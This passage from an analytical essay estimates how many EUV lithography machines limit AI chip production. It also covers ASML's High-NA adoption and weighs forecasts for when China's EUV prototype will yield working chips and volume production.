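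The orders may also overstate what customers need. A chipmaker that fears a shortage has reason to reserve more machines than it expects to use, and many of the industry's booms have ended in cancelled orders. ASML's statement is strong evidence about 2027 but weaker about 2028.

### From machines to chips

The number of wafers that a group of EUV machines can finish is

wafers a year = machines × wafers per hour × hours in a year × uptime / EUV layers per wafer.

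For 100 machines printing 200 wafers an hour, with 80 percent uptime and 20 EUV layers on each wafer, this gives

100 × 200 × 8,760 × 0.8 / 20 ≈ 7.0 million wafers a year.

The table replaces these inputs with ASML's capacity and throughput. TSMC's first 5 nm process used 12 to 14 EUV layers, and later processes probably use more. The 80 percent uptime is the best that customers' machines reached in 2016, so today's figure is likely higher.

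| Machines | Wafers per hour | EUV layers | Wafers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 (capacity in 2026) | 220 | 14 | 7.2 million |
| 65 | 220 | 20 | 5.0 million |
| 65 | 110 | 20 | 2.5 million |
| 110 (possible capacity in 2028) | 220 | 20 | 8.5 million |

Uptime matters less than the other inputs. Raising it from 70 to 95 percent moves the second row from 4.4 to 6.0 million. Throughput is harder to estimate because 220 is a rated speed. A factory gets less if it uses a higher dose of light on difficult layers or if the machine has to wait for wafers, so the third row uses half the rated speed.

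About 63 whole chips the size of NVIDIA's H100 fit on a wafer, and 44 are usable if 70 percent of them work. Under the slow assumptions of the third row, one EUV machine can print the EUV layers for 1.7 million such chips a year. If the stock of AI compute started 2025 at Dean's figure of 8.5 million H100 equivalents and tripled that year, as Epoch AI estimates, it grew by about 17 million. Ten machines could have printed the EUV layers for that many chips, and ASML has shipped hundreds. Most EUV machines were printing chips for phones, computers and memory.

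AI's share can grow quickly, though. If the area of AI processors doubles every year, roughly the recent pace, the machines needed to make them rise from ten in 2025 to 80 in 2028 and 320 in 2030. The total number of machines grows much more slowly. Suppose customers had 300 at the start of 2026. Adding 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years brings the total to 560 by the end of 2028, an increase of 22 to 24 percent a year. That is close to the 25 percent growth in chip production that Dean expected once wafers ran short. ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster, so capacity would grow somewhat faster than the number of machines.

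### Memory, factories and electricity

Other shortages may limit AI compute before EUV does. The memory makers SK Hynix and Micron say the memory chip shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030, van Gerven reports. The same article quotes an executive at Broadcom, which designs AI chips, calling TSMC's capacity a bottleneck. NVIDIA's chief executive has encouraged TSMC to double its most advanced capacity over the next decade, only 7 percent growth a year. Elon Musk complained that chipmakers are comfortable expanding at a rate "much less than we would like" and announced his own factory, Terafab, which Intel has joined.

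The memory shortage is partly a lithography shortage. Memory makers now print more layers with EUV, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. StatementDog's summary attributes the 75 percent growth in ASML's memory business to new factories and to the additional EUV and immersion layers in each new generation of chips. Each AI processor comes with stacks of memory, so a forecaster who treats memory and EUV as separate limits would underestimate how many machines the processor needs.

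Packaging depends less on EUV, because joining a processor to its memory needs only simple lithography. If packaging capacity grows faster than the yearly doubling Dean expected, chip designers will reach the limit on wafers sooner.

Electricity looks like the tighter limit in the long run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 1.7 million chips from one machine draw about 1.2 gigawatts. The doubling trend would require 320 machines in 2030, and the processors they printed that year would draw about 380 gigawatts, not counting memory and cooling. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Unless chips become far more efficient, AI companies would run out of power well before they used all the capacity of the world's EUV machines. These figures are rough, but only a large error would change this conclusion.

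### High-NA EUV as a fresh test

High-NA machines use the same 13.5 nm light with a numerical aperture of 0.55. By the Rayleigh formula their limit is

0.25 × 13.5 nm / 0.55 ≈ 6 nm,

and ASML's roadmap gives 8 nm in practice, compared with 13 nm for standard machines. Before delivering any, ASML wrote that customers would start their research with the machine in 2024 or 2025 and aimed for high-volume manufacturing in 2025 or 2026. Every company that used EUV had placed an order.

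Both dates proved correct. Intel and ASML finished assembling the first commercial machine at Intel's research site in Oregon in 2024. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported in July that Intel was using High-NA in volume production for some of its Panther Lake laptop processors. No forecast made from 1997 to 2015 for production with first-generation EUV was this accurate, judged by when the first products appeared.

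But Intel's use of the machine is limited. It has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both High-NA and standard machines, with matching yields, so High-NA has so far given it more output and experience but no processors that it couldn't make without it. Under the old industry roadmap, this would not have counted as the start of production, which required two producers, because ASML's announcement covers only Intel. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that ASML has also shipped High-NA machines to TSMC for field trials.

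Orders for High-NA machines have lagged behind the technology's development. In October 2025 ASML told investors to expect larger shipments only from 2028, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). In 2022 it had planned to have capacity for 20 machines a year by 2027 or 2028. In July 2026 ASML announced how much more standard EUV and immersion capacity it would add, but gave no figure for High-NA.

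The price explains much of the hesitation. According to heise online, a High-NA machine costs about €350 million and a standard one €170 to €200 million. ASML's roadmap gives both the same throughput of 220 wafers an hour, so the machine cost per exposure is about twice as high with High-NA. A chipmaker gains nothing from that extra cost on a layer that a standard machine can print in one exposure. If the layer needs two standard exposures, the machine costs are about equal, and High-NA saves a mask and an etching step and avoids the risk of misalignment. The saving becomes large only when standard machines need three or more exposures.

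The makers of AI processors have another reason to wait, because High-NA optics expose only about 430 square millimetres at a time, half the usual area. A chip as large as the H100 would need two exposures joined in the middle.

High-NA EUV had more in common with immersion lithography than with the first EUV machines, because its developers already had a working light source and chipmakers could keep much of what they had learned about EUV masks and resists. It arrived on time, which fits the pattern that machines are punctual when little else has to change. Chipmakers have been slow to adopt it, which is consistent with their habit of using more exposures on the old machine for as long as that is cheaper.

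### China's prototype

China has been unable to import EUV machines since 2019, when the Dutch government blocked a sale under American pressure, according to the AI Futures Project. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype. According to Semafor's summary of the investigation, *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers working under false names assembled the machine using parts from older ASML equipment. StratNews Global's *China’s Manhattan Project targets semiconductors* adds that the prototype came from a six-year government programme in which Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes.

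The team finished the prototype in early 2025. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), it fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. James (2026) writes in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the machine still had not exposed a wafer eight months after the Reuters report. One Chinese light-source design converts 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light, while a production source needs about 5.5 percent. ASML's development sources passed through that range between 2013 and 2017.

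In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex, which grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed its 15 W source and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity attracts funding. Chris Mack said much the same of EUV's Western promoters. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought the announcements might also be meant to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. He recalled an earlier Chinese claim to have built a 193 nm machine and said he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

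Forecasts about China's programme range from 2027 to 2044, largely because they refer to different milestones. The median forecast from 27 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was November 2027 for the question *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), but a single prototype might be enough to satisfy its wording. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports an official target of 2028 and a date of 2030 that people close to the project consider more realistic.

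| Forecast by | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Fully functional" Chinese machine | 2027 |
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, chip analyst | Pre-commercial machines | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| UBS, investment bank | Chinese EUV machines | Not within ten years |
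| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production of 5 nm chips | 2037–2044 |

All but the first of these could be true together. The AI Futures Project points out that ASML itself had what could be called pre-commercial machines from 2006 to 2019.

### What ASML's history says about China's dates

The AI Futures Project calculated its dates in two ways. The first assumes China will need 23 years, the time from the founding of EUV LLC in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. Counting from 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a goal, gives 2038. Counting from 2021, when Huawei and its partners began serious work, gives 2044. The second method matches the Chinese prototype of 2025 to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. ASML needed another 12 to 14 years to reach 5 nm production, which gives 2037 to 2039 for China.

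The second range is too narrow because it only reflects doubt about which ASML machine the prototype resembles. If Chinese engineers went through the same stages one and a half times as fast as ASML, the range would be 2033 to 2034. If they took one and a half times as long, it would be 2043 to 2046. One company's history can't show which pace is more likely.

A cruder approach is to multiply the promised wait by 2.1, the median ratio for EUV production forecasts. Counting from December 2025, that moves the official target from mid-2028 to early 2031. But the Chinese target is for chips from a prototype, not for production. ASML's prototypes reached customers in 2006 and researchers used one to make the first EUV test chips in 2008, so by that standard three years from a finished prototype to a working chip isn't hurried.

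The long delays in EUV came after the first test chips, which were made eleven years before the first products. If China makes working chips in 2028 and then needs as long, it will sell chips made with its own EUV machines in 2039, or in 2041 if it makes the first working chips in 2030. This history therefore gives much more reason to doubt that working chips in 2028 would lead to production in 2030 than to doubt the 2028 target itself.

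China could shorten those 11 years considerably. ASML and its suppliers spent many of those years finding out how to get enough light from a tin droplet, and the answer is now public. Chinese engineers can skip dead ends such as xenon, which ASML tried before tin. They can also study imported machines and hire people who worked on ASML's EUV machines. Participants told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML staff. The state also pays for the work whether or not it is profitable, while ASML's suppliers had to justify each investment.

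China's suppliers are far less experienced than ASML's, which included Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both already world leaders in their fields. Even for DUV, Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the resist that China uses, and they have barely begun research on EUV resists. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and one poor component can hold up all the others. TSMC helped ASML find faults by testing its machines on real products, but Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to do the same with domestic machines.

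AI may change the pace more than any of these. The AI Futures Project lists better simulations, automated laboratories and coding assistance among the reasons China might move faster, but notes that physical experiments would still take time. Several of its forecasters have since said they expect AI to be able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027. If they are right, the time ASML took with human engineers is a poor guide to the 2030s, and their own baseline forecast for China is probably too late.

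China's immersion DUV machines offer an earlier test. The state-owned Shanghai Aishengna began producing them in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five went to factories for validation. The plan is for about 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's capacity of around 130 in 2026. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, presented the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, which had forecast Chinese immersion machines for the mid-2030s only a month before.

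But that forecast was for machines in large-scale commercial use that can make 7 nm chips, and five machines under test at 28 nm don't meet it. The news is still some evidence for earlier dates. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that another Chinese company, Yuliangsheng, was aiming to mass-produce such machines in 2027 at the earliest, and Aishengna began a year before that. UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years.

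### Results that would count

The earlier record suggests that forecasters can trust dates for proven machines but should expect long delays for unproven ones. It also suggests that they tend to underestimate how long chipmakers will stay with an established method. The results below would support or weaken these lessons.

| Open forecast | Result in line with the record | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
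| ASML builds about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027 | Close to 85 | Fewer than 70, with orders unfilled |
| ASML can build 20 High-NA machines a year by 2028 | Few orders, with chipmakers double patterning on standard machines | Two or more chipmakers use High-NA for layers they can't otherwise make economically |
| Langdao Silex sells a production light source by 2031 | Still under 100 W in 2031 | 250 W sustained on a customer's machine by then |
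| China makes working chips with its prototype by 2028 | Working chips by about 2030, production many years later | Chips on sale within three years of the first working ones |
| Chinese immersion machines make 7 nm chips at scale in the mid-2030s | Slow validation, then production between 2032 and 2038 | Production at scale before 2030 |

ASML's plan can be checked first, because the company will update its long-term projections on 10 June 2027. The update should show whether the orders behind the expansion are holding. If ASML falls short because customers cancel orders, the shortfall would be much stronger evidence about forecasts of AI spending than about ASML's ability to build machines.

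Forecasts about China's programme will be harder to score, because a government that wants chips at any price can put a machine into production long before a commercial factory would buy it. ASML's customers, who could use multiple patterning instead, turned down EUV machines that processed 40 wafers an hour. A Chinese factory with no other way to make 5 nm chips in quantity might accept 20, and would then be in production in the everyday sense but make few chips. The forecasting question that accompanies RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap* is whether China will have EUV machines capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030, which avoids this problem.
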